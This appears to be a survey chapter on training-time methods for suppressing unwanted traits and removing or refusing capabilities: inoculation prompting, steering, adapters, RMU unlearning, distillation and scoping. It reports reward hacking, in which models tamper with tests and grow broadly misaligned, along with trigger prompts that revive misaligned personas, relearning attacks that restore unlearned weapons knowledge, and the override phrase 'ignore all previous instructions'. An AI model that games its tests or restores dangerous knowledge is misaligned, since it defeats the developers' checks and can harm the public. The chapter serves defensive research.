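Suppose an engineer's debugging reply opens by agreeing with the user, and the model would open that way with probability 0.05. The training push towards agreeing is one minus that probability, or 0.95. If an instruction to agree raises the probability to 0.90, the push falls to 0.10. The instruction doesn't help the model find the bug, so the push towards debugging stays about as strong.

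### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed doing this with a prompt at about the same time, in separate papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. The training prompts include an instruction to show the unwanted trait. The developer fine-tunes the model on them as usual, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

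Tan and colleagues first tried this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts included an instruction about capitals instead, it afterwards used normal capitalisation but still often answered in Spanish.

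The method also reduced emergent misalignment. A single instruction describing the assistant as malicious worked on three datasets, including one of odd but harmless tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, such as writing insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports similar results for three models with 6.9 billion weights each. A strong instruction cut their misaligned answers from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

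The meaning of the instruction matters. A prompt that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the faulty code gave no protection. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on answers written in Spanish and in capitals, with only "You are Bob" as the instruction. This suppressed Spanish about as well as explicitly asking for Spanish did, but it worked less well for an assistant called Alice who wrote in capitals.

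Wichers and colleagues tested more practical problems. In one, every training example was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. After training with two of their four instructions, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, presumably because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. In another problem, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings. Training with an instruction to rate such reviews higher stopped the model from relying on ambiance later, and the best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy.

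Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing an instruction by measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted trait. In four of five cases, this strength correlated with later protection at between 0.57 and 0.90. Small changes in wording can still matter a lot. On the common-divisor data that teaches a model to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

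That experiment measured how often the model confirmed a false claim, but the coding company also needs its assistant to give the right diagnosis. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the common-divisor test to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculation rarely led the model to correct the user.

### Preventative steering

Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025. It adds a vector to the network's activations instead of words to the prompt. To find the vector, the developer has the model answer questions under instructions to show the trait, and again under instructions to show its opposite. Subtracting the average activations at one layer gives

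$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{opposite}}.$$

During fine-tuning, the developer replaces the activations $h$ at that layer with $h+\epsilon v$, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the vector $v$. The developer removes the vector when training ends.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting on data that teach a 7-billion-parameter model an "evil" persona. The researchers also made a version of the data with every answer in capitals, a harmless habit that a selective method should let the model learn. They set both methods to a strength at which the model still learned about half of the capitalisation. On moderately evil data, the model scored 34.3 out of 100 for the persona without either method, 2.0 with prompting and 1.3 with steering. On extreme data, the scores were 91.7, 31.6 and 33.3. Stronger settings blocked the persona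 almost completely, but they also blocked the capitalisation.

Steering and prompting differed more when the model was already evil. After further training on extreme data, the persona score was 61 points lower with steering than without protection, but less than one point lower with prompting. The prompting runs chose among three instructions at random. A single fixed instruction did better on a moderately evil model, lowering the score by about 5 points, compared with 28 for steering.

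The expression $1-p$ can't explain why training would reduce an existing trait, because it is never negative. But it describes a single answer. If a fraction $q$ of the training answers show the trait, the average push is $q-p$, which turns negative once the model shows the trait more often than the data do. Take $q=0.90$:

| Probability that the model shows the trait | Average push towards the trait | Average loss |
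|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.70 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | −0.09 | 0.47 |

In the last row, the temporary vector supplies more of the trait than the data shows, so training pushes the weights away from the trait. The loss is also higher than in the middle row. Grant and colleagues similarly found that steering reversed the gradient along the trait's direction and could raise the loss, while prompting brought that part of the gradient close to zero and lowered the loss.

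This explanation is also incomplete. When the researchers removed the part of the gradient along the trait's direction, steering protected the model less but still had some effect, and prompting worked as well as before.

The original theory of inoculation prompting was instead that a model told to misbehave is obeying when it does so, and therefore stays obedient. In the discussion below *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the technique, a member of the project gave up this theory. They suggested that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, which is the overshoot in the table, so training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona.

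### Inoculation adapters

An adapter can supply traits that are hard to bring out with words. Riché and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Train an adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the task data, which show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Discard the first adapter and use the model with the second.

If $W$ is a block of the original weights and $x$ its input, the output during the second step is

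$$Wx+B_{\text{trait}}A_{\text{trait}}x+B_{\text{task}}A_{\text{task}}x.$$

Each adapter is a product of two thin matrices, and training updates only $A_{\text{task}}$ and $B_{\text{task}}$. Deleting the middle term after training ideally leaves a model that has learned only the task.

The data for the first adapter don't have to resemble the task data. In one experiment, the task data were dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and the model was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. Riché and colleagues trained the first adapter on 5,000 general conversations in which another model had rewritten the answers to be grossly misaligned. Across six set-ups, general data like this worked about as well as data matched to the task, so a developer could reuse one adapter for several fine-tuning jobs. A frozen adapter with random weights gave no protection,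 and an adapter trained on the wrong trait gave less protection than one trained on the right trait.

They also tried a gated version, which learns how strongly to apply the frozen adapter to each token. Another version uses complementary gates, which weaken the task adapter wherever they strengthen the frozen one. All three versions worked, which is more evidence against the obedience theory, because an adapter contains no instruction for the model to obey.

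### Reward hacking in production training

The experiments so far used fine-tuning on written examples. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues applied inoculation prompting to Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to get a high score, for instance by tampering with the tests for a program. Models that learned to reward hack also became misaligned more broadly. According to Riché and colleagues, a prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable cut this misalignment by 75–90%.

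This is the best evidence that inoculation can work outside small experiments. But the models still learned to reward hack, so the prompt mainly kept reward hacking from generalising into broader misconduct. A company that wants honest solutions to programming tasks would also have to fix its tests.

Reinforcement learning adds another problem because the model produces its own attempts. A prompt that permits cheating can lead it to cheat more often, and training then rewards the cheats that succeed. Azarbal and colleagues avoid this with a method called recontextualisation. They have the model make its attempts under a prompt that discourages cheating, then train it as if each attempt were a response to a prompt that encourages cheating.

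A general prompt was enough in Anthropic's training, but fine-tuning on examples needed quite specific instructions. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out this tension and suggests the cause may be simple and mechanical. One possibility is that reinforcement learning trains a model on behaviour it has just produced under the prompt, so the prompt already makes that behaviour likely, whereas written examples may contain a kind of cheating that a general prompt would never have brought out.

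### The comparison over nine set-ups

Riché and colleagues compared their adapters with prompting, preventative steering, CAFT and a KL penalty. They used models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the nine set-ups paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one, and both could spread to new situations. Wanted traits included citing academic sources and stating how confident the model is, and unwanted ones included flattery, hate speech and emergent misalignment.

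To combine the set-ups, they put both traits on a common scale. If $D$ is the measured level of the wanted trait and $U$ that of the unwanted one, then

$$\tilde D=\frac{D-D_0}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_0},\qquad \tilde U=\frac{U-U_0}{U_{\text{mixed}}-U_0}.$$

The subscript 0 marks the original model, "clean" marks a model trained on data without the unwanted trait, and "mixed" marks a model trained on both traits with no protection. Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. An ideal method would have $\tilde D=1$ and $\tilde U=0$. On average, the methods compared as follows.

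| Method | Suppressing the unwanted trait | Keeping the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inoculation adapter | Strongest of the three adapters | Worse than prompting or steering |
| Gated adapter | Better than steering | About the same as steering |
| Adapter with complementary gates | About the same as steering | About the same as with no protection |

For any given level of the wanted trait, the best adapter suppressed the unwanted trait more than the other methods did. Prompting and steering came next, ahead of CAFT and the KL penalty. The confidence intervals are wide, and the ranking varied a lot between set-ups. Riché and colleagues say they can't draw firm conclusions beyond these nine cases.

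The selection of results favoured the older methods. In the four set-ups about emergent misalignment, the scores for prompting and steering were each the best of three versions, and the KL penalty's score was the best of three strengths in every set-up. The adapters were the first ones the researchers trained. However, CAFT took its unwanted directions from the inoculation adapter, while the original method takes them from a model fine-tuned on the task, so its score may not reflect how well the original would do. The comparison is a good reason to try adapters, but a developer would still need to compare them with prompting on their own data.

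### Suppressing a new capability

A prompt can't bring out something the model is unable to do. To test a skill the model lacked, Riché and colleagues invented a cipher that moves the first letter of each word 7 places along the alphabet, the second letter 8 places, and so on, so the French word "oui" becomes "vcr". They fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters on French answers in this cipher, hoping it would learn to answer in French without learning to encode.

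Ordinary fine-tuning slowly taught the model the cipher. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the decoded French rose from close to zero after 5,000 examples to above 0.20 after 50,000. An instruction explaining the cipher didn't prevent this. With any of the three inoculation adapters, the model learned to answer in French and did not reliably learn the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French.

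Adapters also did well in two other cases where prompting was weak. In one, a safety-trained model refused the instruction to produce hate speech, so the instruction couldn't account for the hate speech in the training data. In the other, a base model, which has had no assistant training, followed instructions unreliably. Preventative steering succeeded in two of the three cases.

The cipher result is the most relevant to containing capabilities, since most work on inoculation concerns dispositions. It suggests that the coding company could train an adapter on exploits, attach it while the assistant learns from bug reports that contain attacks, and then delete it. But exploiting a flaw and repairing it are not separate skills in the way that the cipher and French were. The cipher adapter also needed about 48,000 training examples, nearly as many as the task did. And the company would have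 to build and guard an adapter that has the skill it wants to keep out of the assistant.

### When the wanted trait disappears too

In the experiment on Spanish and capitals, the instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 use fewer capitals. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) attributes such losses to conditionalisation. If every training example contains the same instruction, the model may learn to show everything it has learned only when that instruction is present.

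They tested this in seven set-ups from the earlier papers. With a fixed instruction, the wanted trait often weakened along with the unwanted one, and for two pairs of traits the wanted one almost disappeared. Irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about honey or the planet Venus, suppressed some traits in most set-ups, sometimes as strongly as a real inoculation prompt. Those sentences can't have made the trait less surprising, so part of the apparent benefit of inoculation must come from the change of prompt between training and testing.

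Using thousands of different wordings of the instruction usually restored the wanted trait, because the model's behaviour could no longer depend on a fixed phrase. But the unwanted trait usually came back too.

Grant and colleagues found that irrelevant prompts had much less effect. Random sentences left 97% of the evil persona in place, and neutral instructions left 95%. The studies' set-ups differ, and Grant and colleagues also removed much of the remaining persona by changing the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) at test time. Riché and Warncke used weaker models and one random seed per result, and they still think inoculation mainly affects the targeted trait when it works well.

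Conditionalisation may also explain why inoculation worked on the hard-coded programs. None of the instructions made that base model cheat before training, so they can't have reduced the pressure to learn cheating at the start. The model may have quickly learned to connect the instruction with cheating, which then reduced the pressure to learn cheating as a general habit.

An instruction can also ask for exactly what the data teach, such as giving harmful medical advice when that is all the data contain. Riché and Warncke warn that the model then has almost nothing left to learn. A low rate of misalignment may then only mean that training had little effect. A developer can check for this by using an irrelevant sentence as a control and measuring the wanted trait under a prompt that never appeared in training.

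### Traits that return under a trigger

A model that has learned to show a trait only under certain prompts may also show it under similar ones. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The model seemed safe without a system prompt, but several harmless system prompts made it misaligned. The same prompts did not misalign the original model or one trained on secure code.

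They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against adopting the persona of a notorious dictator. Without inoculation, models adopted the persona in 31% of answers to a question about their name. After inoculation, most models almost never did so in the ordinary test, but the rate was close to 100% when the training instruction was present. Prompts with a similar form also triggered the persona, including some that asked for the opposite. The effect varied greatly between random seeds, and far fewer prompts triggered the persona when a different inoculation prompt was used.

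Triggers can survive even when the training prompts vary. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users openly requested for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues retested such models with questions framed like the training requests. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to these questions 7.1% of the time, but almost never to the ordinary questions. GPT-4o was barely affected. The coding company should therefore test its special version for the vetted security team with unrelated questions framed like the team's requests for exploits.

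Training a model on its own answers can make an inoculation prompt less likely to trigger misaligned behaviour later. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When the training data came from another model, repeating that prompt later produced misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers, the rate fell to 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts had no effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses both the model's own answers and written reasoning, so it may leave weaker triggers than fine-tuning on examples does.

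An inoculation adapter should leave fewer triggers, because the developer removes it and users can't restore it with a prompt. Riché and colleagues tested this in three set-ups with harmless prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its key words or were about the same field. Inoculation prompting left many strong triggers. The plain adapter added none, the gated version added a few weak ones, and the version with complementary gates added several clear ones that were weaker than those from prompting. In two of the set-ups, an automated auditor searched for more triggers. The prompts it found made models trained with the plain or gated adapter no more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence that few triggers remain.

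### Stratified inoculation

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address both the lost traits and the triggers. They argue that inoculating every example never shows the model how to behave without the instruction. Their method, stratified inoculation, uses a small number of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one:

1. Select examples that are almost certainly clean. In the main experiments, these made up 5% of the data.
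2. Repeat them until they fill 25% of the training set, keeping its total size the same.
3. Give them varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. Some are neutral, some are unrelated statements, some ask for the opposite trait, and some explicitly reject the inoculation prompt.
4. Give all the other examples the usual inoculation prompt.

They compared this with ordinary inoculation on the same 5% of clean examples. In the table, leakage is the average level of the unwanted trait under six kinds of prompt that don't ask for it. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the first figure in each pair is for ordinary inoculation.

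| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Wanted trait | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself / flattery | 93.6 → 95.4 | 50.7 → 25.3 |
| French / capital letters | 52.9 → 71.2 | 31.1 → 5.2 |
| Stating confidence / poetic style | 67.9 → 81.0 | 21.0 → 14.1 |
| Historical background / dangerous sports advice | 76.7 → 83.0 | 62.5 → 31.6 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 87.9 → 80.1 | 79.1 → 28.6 |
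| Conditional guidance / dangerous medical advice | 82.9 → 90.2 | 72.9 → 29.7 |

Leakage fell in every set-up, and only the financial set-up lost some of the wanted trait. Broad misalignment also fell for all three kinds of harmful advice, including from 29.3% to 10.6% for medical advice. Repeating the clean examples while keeping the inoculation prompt on every example helped less, so the varied prompts account for part of the improvement.

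Training on the small clean set alone, repeated about 20 times, is simpler than stratified inoculation and comes close to its results. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that, on a scale from 0 to 1, this kept 0.91 of the wanted trait with leakage of 0.05, while stratified inoculation kept 0.97 with leakage of 0.12. However, in the financial set-up, the validity filter rejected nearly half of the answers from models trained only on the repeated clean data. A developer should test this baseline before deciding that the mixed data are worth using.

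Leakage rose substantially when examples with the unwanted trait were mistaken for clean ones and given the varied prompts, but inoculating a clean example by mistake did little harm. A developer who is unsure whether an example is clean should therefore inoculate it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues knew which examples were clean because they had constructed them, and the errors they tested were random. A real classifier's errors may be more systematic.

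Stratified inoculation leaves the unwanted trait in the model's weights, and the trait still appears when someone asks for it with the inoculation prompt. Replacing up to half of the inoculated answers with clean ones weakened this response roughly in proportion to the share replaced. The researchers also made the trait depend on a password in the prompt, which a company could strip from ordinary users' messages, but this too leaves the trait in the weights.

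For the debugging data, the company's clean examples could be conversations in which an engineer rejects a wrong diagnosis and explains the real fault, and the company could inoculate the rest. The clean examples would also show the assistant how to correct a user, which it rarely learns from inoculation alone.

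## Removing or refusing out-of-scope abilities in a finished model

A company sometimes has to restrict a model after training, because it downloaded the weights from someone else or its testers found an unwanted ability late. By then it can't filter the pretraining data or build in removable modules. It can try to erase the ability from the weights, which researchers call unlearning, or leave the ability there and make the model refuse requests outside its job, which they call scoping. For the coding company, unlearning aims for the status "absent from the weights", and scoping aims for "present but refused".

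### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a widely used unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), and a test of dangerous knowledge made up of four-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical weapons. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most dangerous facts, because publishing those would help attackers.

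RMU needs a forget set of texts on the dangerous subject and a retain set of ordinary text. It works as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and pick a random direction $u$ in the space of internal activations.
2. Run the model on forget text and penalise the distance between its activations at one layer and a fixed multiple of $u$.
3. Run the model and the frozen copy on retain text and penalise any difference between their activations at that layer.
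4. Add the two penalties and update the weights in that layer and the two before it.

In symbols, the loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{retain}}}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $h_\theta(t)$ is the model's activation on token $t$, $h_0(t)$ is the frozen copy's, $c$ sets how far to push and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. After training, the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless vector for any text on the dangerous subject, so they have little to build an answer from.

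The table shows percentages of correct answers before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25% on the first two tests.

| Model | Biology (WMDP) | Cybersecurity (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The model lost little general knowledge overall, but it lost more in subjects close to what was removed. Scores on virology and computer security fell sharply, while scores on college biology and computer science held up. The retain set was text from Wikipedia, which gave the model few examples of harmless security knowledge. The coding company could use examples of repairs as its retain set, but an earlier version of the method worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because similar text tended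 to teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

### How much knowledge returns

RMU's inventors acknowledged that it may hide knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers. They did not design it to withstand later fine-tuning. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested how much knowledge such methods leave behind.

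The difficulty is that retraining a model on forbidden facts could simply teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger therefore used facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of different historical events. They made an 8-billion-weight model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Their measure was

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

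The rate was at least 88% for RMU and two other methods, although the retraining used only 628 questions. These figures come from settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when more aggressive unlearning with RMU cut accuracy on the retained material to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. With these facts, the recovery rate dropped below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods but stayed high for RMU. Testing unlearning on invented facts taught in fine-tuning can therefore make a method look more effective than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

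Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that retraining on data unrelated to the forbidden subject restored almost all of the original performance after unlearning with RMU or another method. A customer who fine-tunes a coding assistant for another purpose could therefore accidentally restore exploit knowledge that had been removed.

Deeb and Roger's result covers facts, and they point out that their test doesn't work for a skill such as coding, because practising one part of a skill helps with the others. So the coding company can't use the 88% figure to estimate how much exploit skill would return. The result is still a good reason not to list exploits as "absent from the weights" based on RMU alone.

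### Why the changes are easy to reverse

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, examined the model's activations to find out why retraining can undo unlearning. In a principal component analysis on the forget set, a few directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the model along these dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Retraining reversed much less of the change along the minor directions.

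Using a simplified model of training, they derived the share of the change that retraining recovers along direction $k$:

$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-a\sigma_k^2T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $a$ is a constant. Suppose an attacker has trained long enough to recover 95% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training would have recovered only about 3%.

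Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with RMU and with two 2025 techniques by Sondej and Yang: MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain network blocks perpendicular to the original outputs, and CIR, which removes dominant directions from each weight update. The table gives results on cybersecurity questions for Llama-3.1-8B, with Deeb and Roger's retraining test as the attack.

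| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Retraining reversed about 90% of the drop caused by RMU, but only 18% of the drop from the best combination, which also preserved general knowledge almost completely. Most of this improvement comes from CIR, since MCU did very little when Xiao and colleagues used it without CIR.

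Other recent methods also slow the return of unlearned knowledge. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) started with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the text to be forgotten (the forget set) as answers to avoid. After fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set, a model unlearned with NPO answered 63% of the biology questions correctly, about the same as without unlearning. Adding the paper's protection kept the figure to 36%. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) computed each training update by treating a block of weights as a matrix instead of as separate numbers. This made the forgotten text harder to extract after retraining with every unlearning loss the paper compared.

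A determined attacker may still do better than these tests suggest. Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates and training lengths, and recovered the knowledge from a model that another team had specifically protected against fine-tuning. A developer needs to run the same kind of search on the newer methods before relying on them for an open-weight release.

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers may not need to change them. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) instead redirects activations while the model runs, a step that anyone with the weights could skip. On Zephyr-7B, the redirection cut accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to guessing, while general knowledge scores fell by less than one point.

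### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

If hidden knowledge remains in the old weights, a developer can move the wanted behaviour into new ones. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed why changing a model's outputs isn't enough. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second model, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the oracle's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

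Both students came to match the oracle almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual model learned it much faster. The student with random starting weights learned about as slowly as the oracle, which had never seen Korean.

No developer has an oracle for a dangerous real-world subject, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. The student learned the wanted abilities and, in most cases, resisted retraining far better than its teacher did. The result depended on the quality of the unlearning. One arithmetic experiment aimed to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division. RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones. Another method left it with 80% and 1.3%, and produced a more robust student.

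Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. They called this UNDO. If $\theta$ stands for the unlearned weights and $N$ for random noise, the student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N,$$

and then learns to imitate the undamaged version. With $\alpha=0.6$, for example, each weight keeps 40% of its value before the noise. More damage made the forgotten ability harder to restore but required more training to repair the rest. This fits subliminal learning, which also depends on the student and teacher having similar starting weights.

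At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted retraining as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60–80% as much computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which makes it attractive to developers who can't label a whole pretraining set. However, the language model had only 100 million weights, and separating English from Korean is much easier than separating repairs from exploits.

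The gains were smaller for Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion weights. UNDO made dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to restore, but general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. For developers who already distil large models into cheaper ones, unlearning beforehand would add little cost.

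*DUET* (2026) used a prompt to make a teacher withhold knowledge about Harry Potter without changing its weights, then trained a student to behave the same way without the prompt. Telling the models to ignore all previous instructions largely stopped the teacher from withholding the knowledge but had little effect on the student. The test used only a hostile prompt, so it doesn't show how the student would respond to retraining.

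### Training a model to stay on its subject

Unlearning requires a list of things to remove. The developer of a billing assistant can't write that list, because they can describe the few things the assistant should do but there are too many others to name. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues cite a car dealership in California whose customer chatbot wrote Python scripts for visitors at the dealership's expense.

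Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared ways to prevent this. They gave models of 7 to 8 billion weights examples of requests to accept and requests to reject, then tested them on both kinds and on kinds of request that had not appeared in training. The main methods were:

- **System prompt:** an instruction to answer only requests about the chosen task and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else.
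- **Supervised fine-tuning:** training on good answers to accepted requests and on the refusal sentence for the others.
- **Preference training:** training on pairs of answers, with the good answer preferred for accepted requests and the refusal preferred for the others.
- **Probe:** a small separate classifier that reads the model's activations and decides whether to let the request through.
- **Circuit breakers:** training that disrupts the model's activations on rejected requests.

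Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024 to stop models from answering harmful requests. If $r_0(x)$ is the original model's activation on request $x$ and $r_\theta(x)$ the new one, the two parts of the loss are

$$L_{\text{accept}}=\lVert r_\theta(x)-r_0(x)\rVert^2,\qquad L_{\text{reject}}=\max\big(0,\cos(r_\theta(x),r_0(x))\big).$$

The first part of the loss keeps activations on accepted requests where they were, much as RMU does for its retain set. The second part is lowest when the activations on a rejected request are perpendicular to the original ones or point away from them. The model then often repeats meaningless words instead of politely declining, so a product would need to detect this and show a proper message.

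The system prompt was clearly inadequate. The best of the other methods depended on how varied the irrelevant requests in training were. When the assistant's job was to judge whether a review was positive, circuit breakers did relatively well with only one or a few kinds of irrelevant request. Fine-tuning did much better once there were more kinds. Yunis and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same, so the difference came from the variety. In other tests, most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples.

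The billing example at the start shows why variety matters. If every irrelevant request in training is for a summary, "refuse summaries" fits the data as well as "refuse everything except reviews". Each new kind of irrelevant request eliminates more of these narrow rules.

Another experiment is closer to the coding company's case. The model had to accept maths problems and requests to compute a described function's result, and its training included six kinds of request to reject. The unfamiliar requests in the last column were general questions and everyday tasks such as writing a recipe.

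| Method | In-scope requests refused | Familiar out-of-scope requests refused | Unfamiliar out-of-scope requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 26% | 100% | 64% |

The fine-tuned model answered about half of the unfamiliar requests, so training on six kinds of irrelevant request was not enough for this task. Results varied a lot between kinds of request. The model trained with circuit breakers refused 16% of in-scope requests. The system prompt, which all the trained models used, probably caused these refusals, since circuit breakers preserve the model's existing behaviour on accepted requests. A better prompt might reduce them.

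Circuit breakers were also hard to tune, and small changes in training length could greatly alter the results. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe unless the developer's examples lack variety. Circuit breakers resisted hostile prompts better than ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because they changed activations throughout the prompt, while fine-tuning changed them mainly near the end. No method came close to stopping every attack.

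Delcourt and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small test on models with 1 and 3 billion weights, meant to answer only science and technology questions. Prompts failed to keep the models on their subject. Probes held accuracy on other subjects to 5% or less, but also lowered accuracy on permitted questions by 6.5% for the larger model and 18% for the smaller one.

### Refusal that a user can configure

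Training a separate model for every customer's rules would be expensive. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CR-VLM, a method for models that read images and text. A small added network changes the main model's activations as that model runs, so a developer can train a new small network for each set of rules without changing the main model's weights.

The researchers found the direction that corresponds to refusing by adding the beginning of a refusal, such as "Sorry", to out-of-scope requests and measuring how the average activation changed. Asking for a refusal in the prompt gave a weaker signal, because many of these models answered anyway. The small network then learned to move activations in the refusal direction for out-of-scope requests and leave them unchanged for other requests. Another part of the training made the network respond to the image as well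 as the text.

Yang and Liu's team tested four models on six school and university subjects, training on 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope examples in each case. According to human raters, CR-VLM refused between 79.5% and 99.5% of out-of-scope requests and at most 10.5% of in-scope ones. Fine-tuning with an adapter was much less consistent, refusing between 7.5% and 100% of out-of-scope requests and up to 46.5% of in-scope ones.

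One essential term in the loss makes the average change for out-of-scope requests perpendicular to the average change for in-scope requests. Without it, one model refused between 80.5% and 100% of in-scope requests, up from at most 9.5%. Its refusals of out-of-scope requests hardly changed, so a developer who measured only those would have missed the problem. Yang and colleagues explain that the small network had learned to push everything towards refusal.

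These results are promising for companies that control the whole system. But the test questions came from the same two collections as the training examples, so they were an easier test than the unfamiliar requests in Yunis and colleagues' experiments.

### Non-transferable learning

Another approach makes the model incompetent outside its domain instead of making it refuse. Lixu Wang and colleagues introduced non-transferable learning in 2021, mainly to stop people from using a copied image classifier for purposes its owner had not authorised. In simplified form, training minimises

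$$L=L_A-\min(\beta,\;\gamma\,L_B\,D),$$

where $L_A$ is the loss on the authorised domain, $L_B$ is the loss on another domain and $D$ measures how differently the network represents the two. The minus sign rewards the network for doing badly on the second domain. The cap $\beta$ is necessary because the network could otherwise keep lowering $L$ for ever by getting worse at $B$, at the expense of the authorised task. If the developer has no examples from $B$, a generator can produce altered versions of the authorised data to stand in for them.

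Later work exposed two weaknesses. Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that the damage spread to domains nobody had meant to block, including slightly altered versions of the authorised images. They could also restore the model's performance on the blocked domain by fine-tuning on a small amount of altered authorised data. In 2025, Xiang and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need to change the weights, because disguising forbidden images to resemble authorised ones greatly improved the model's answers.

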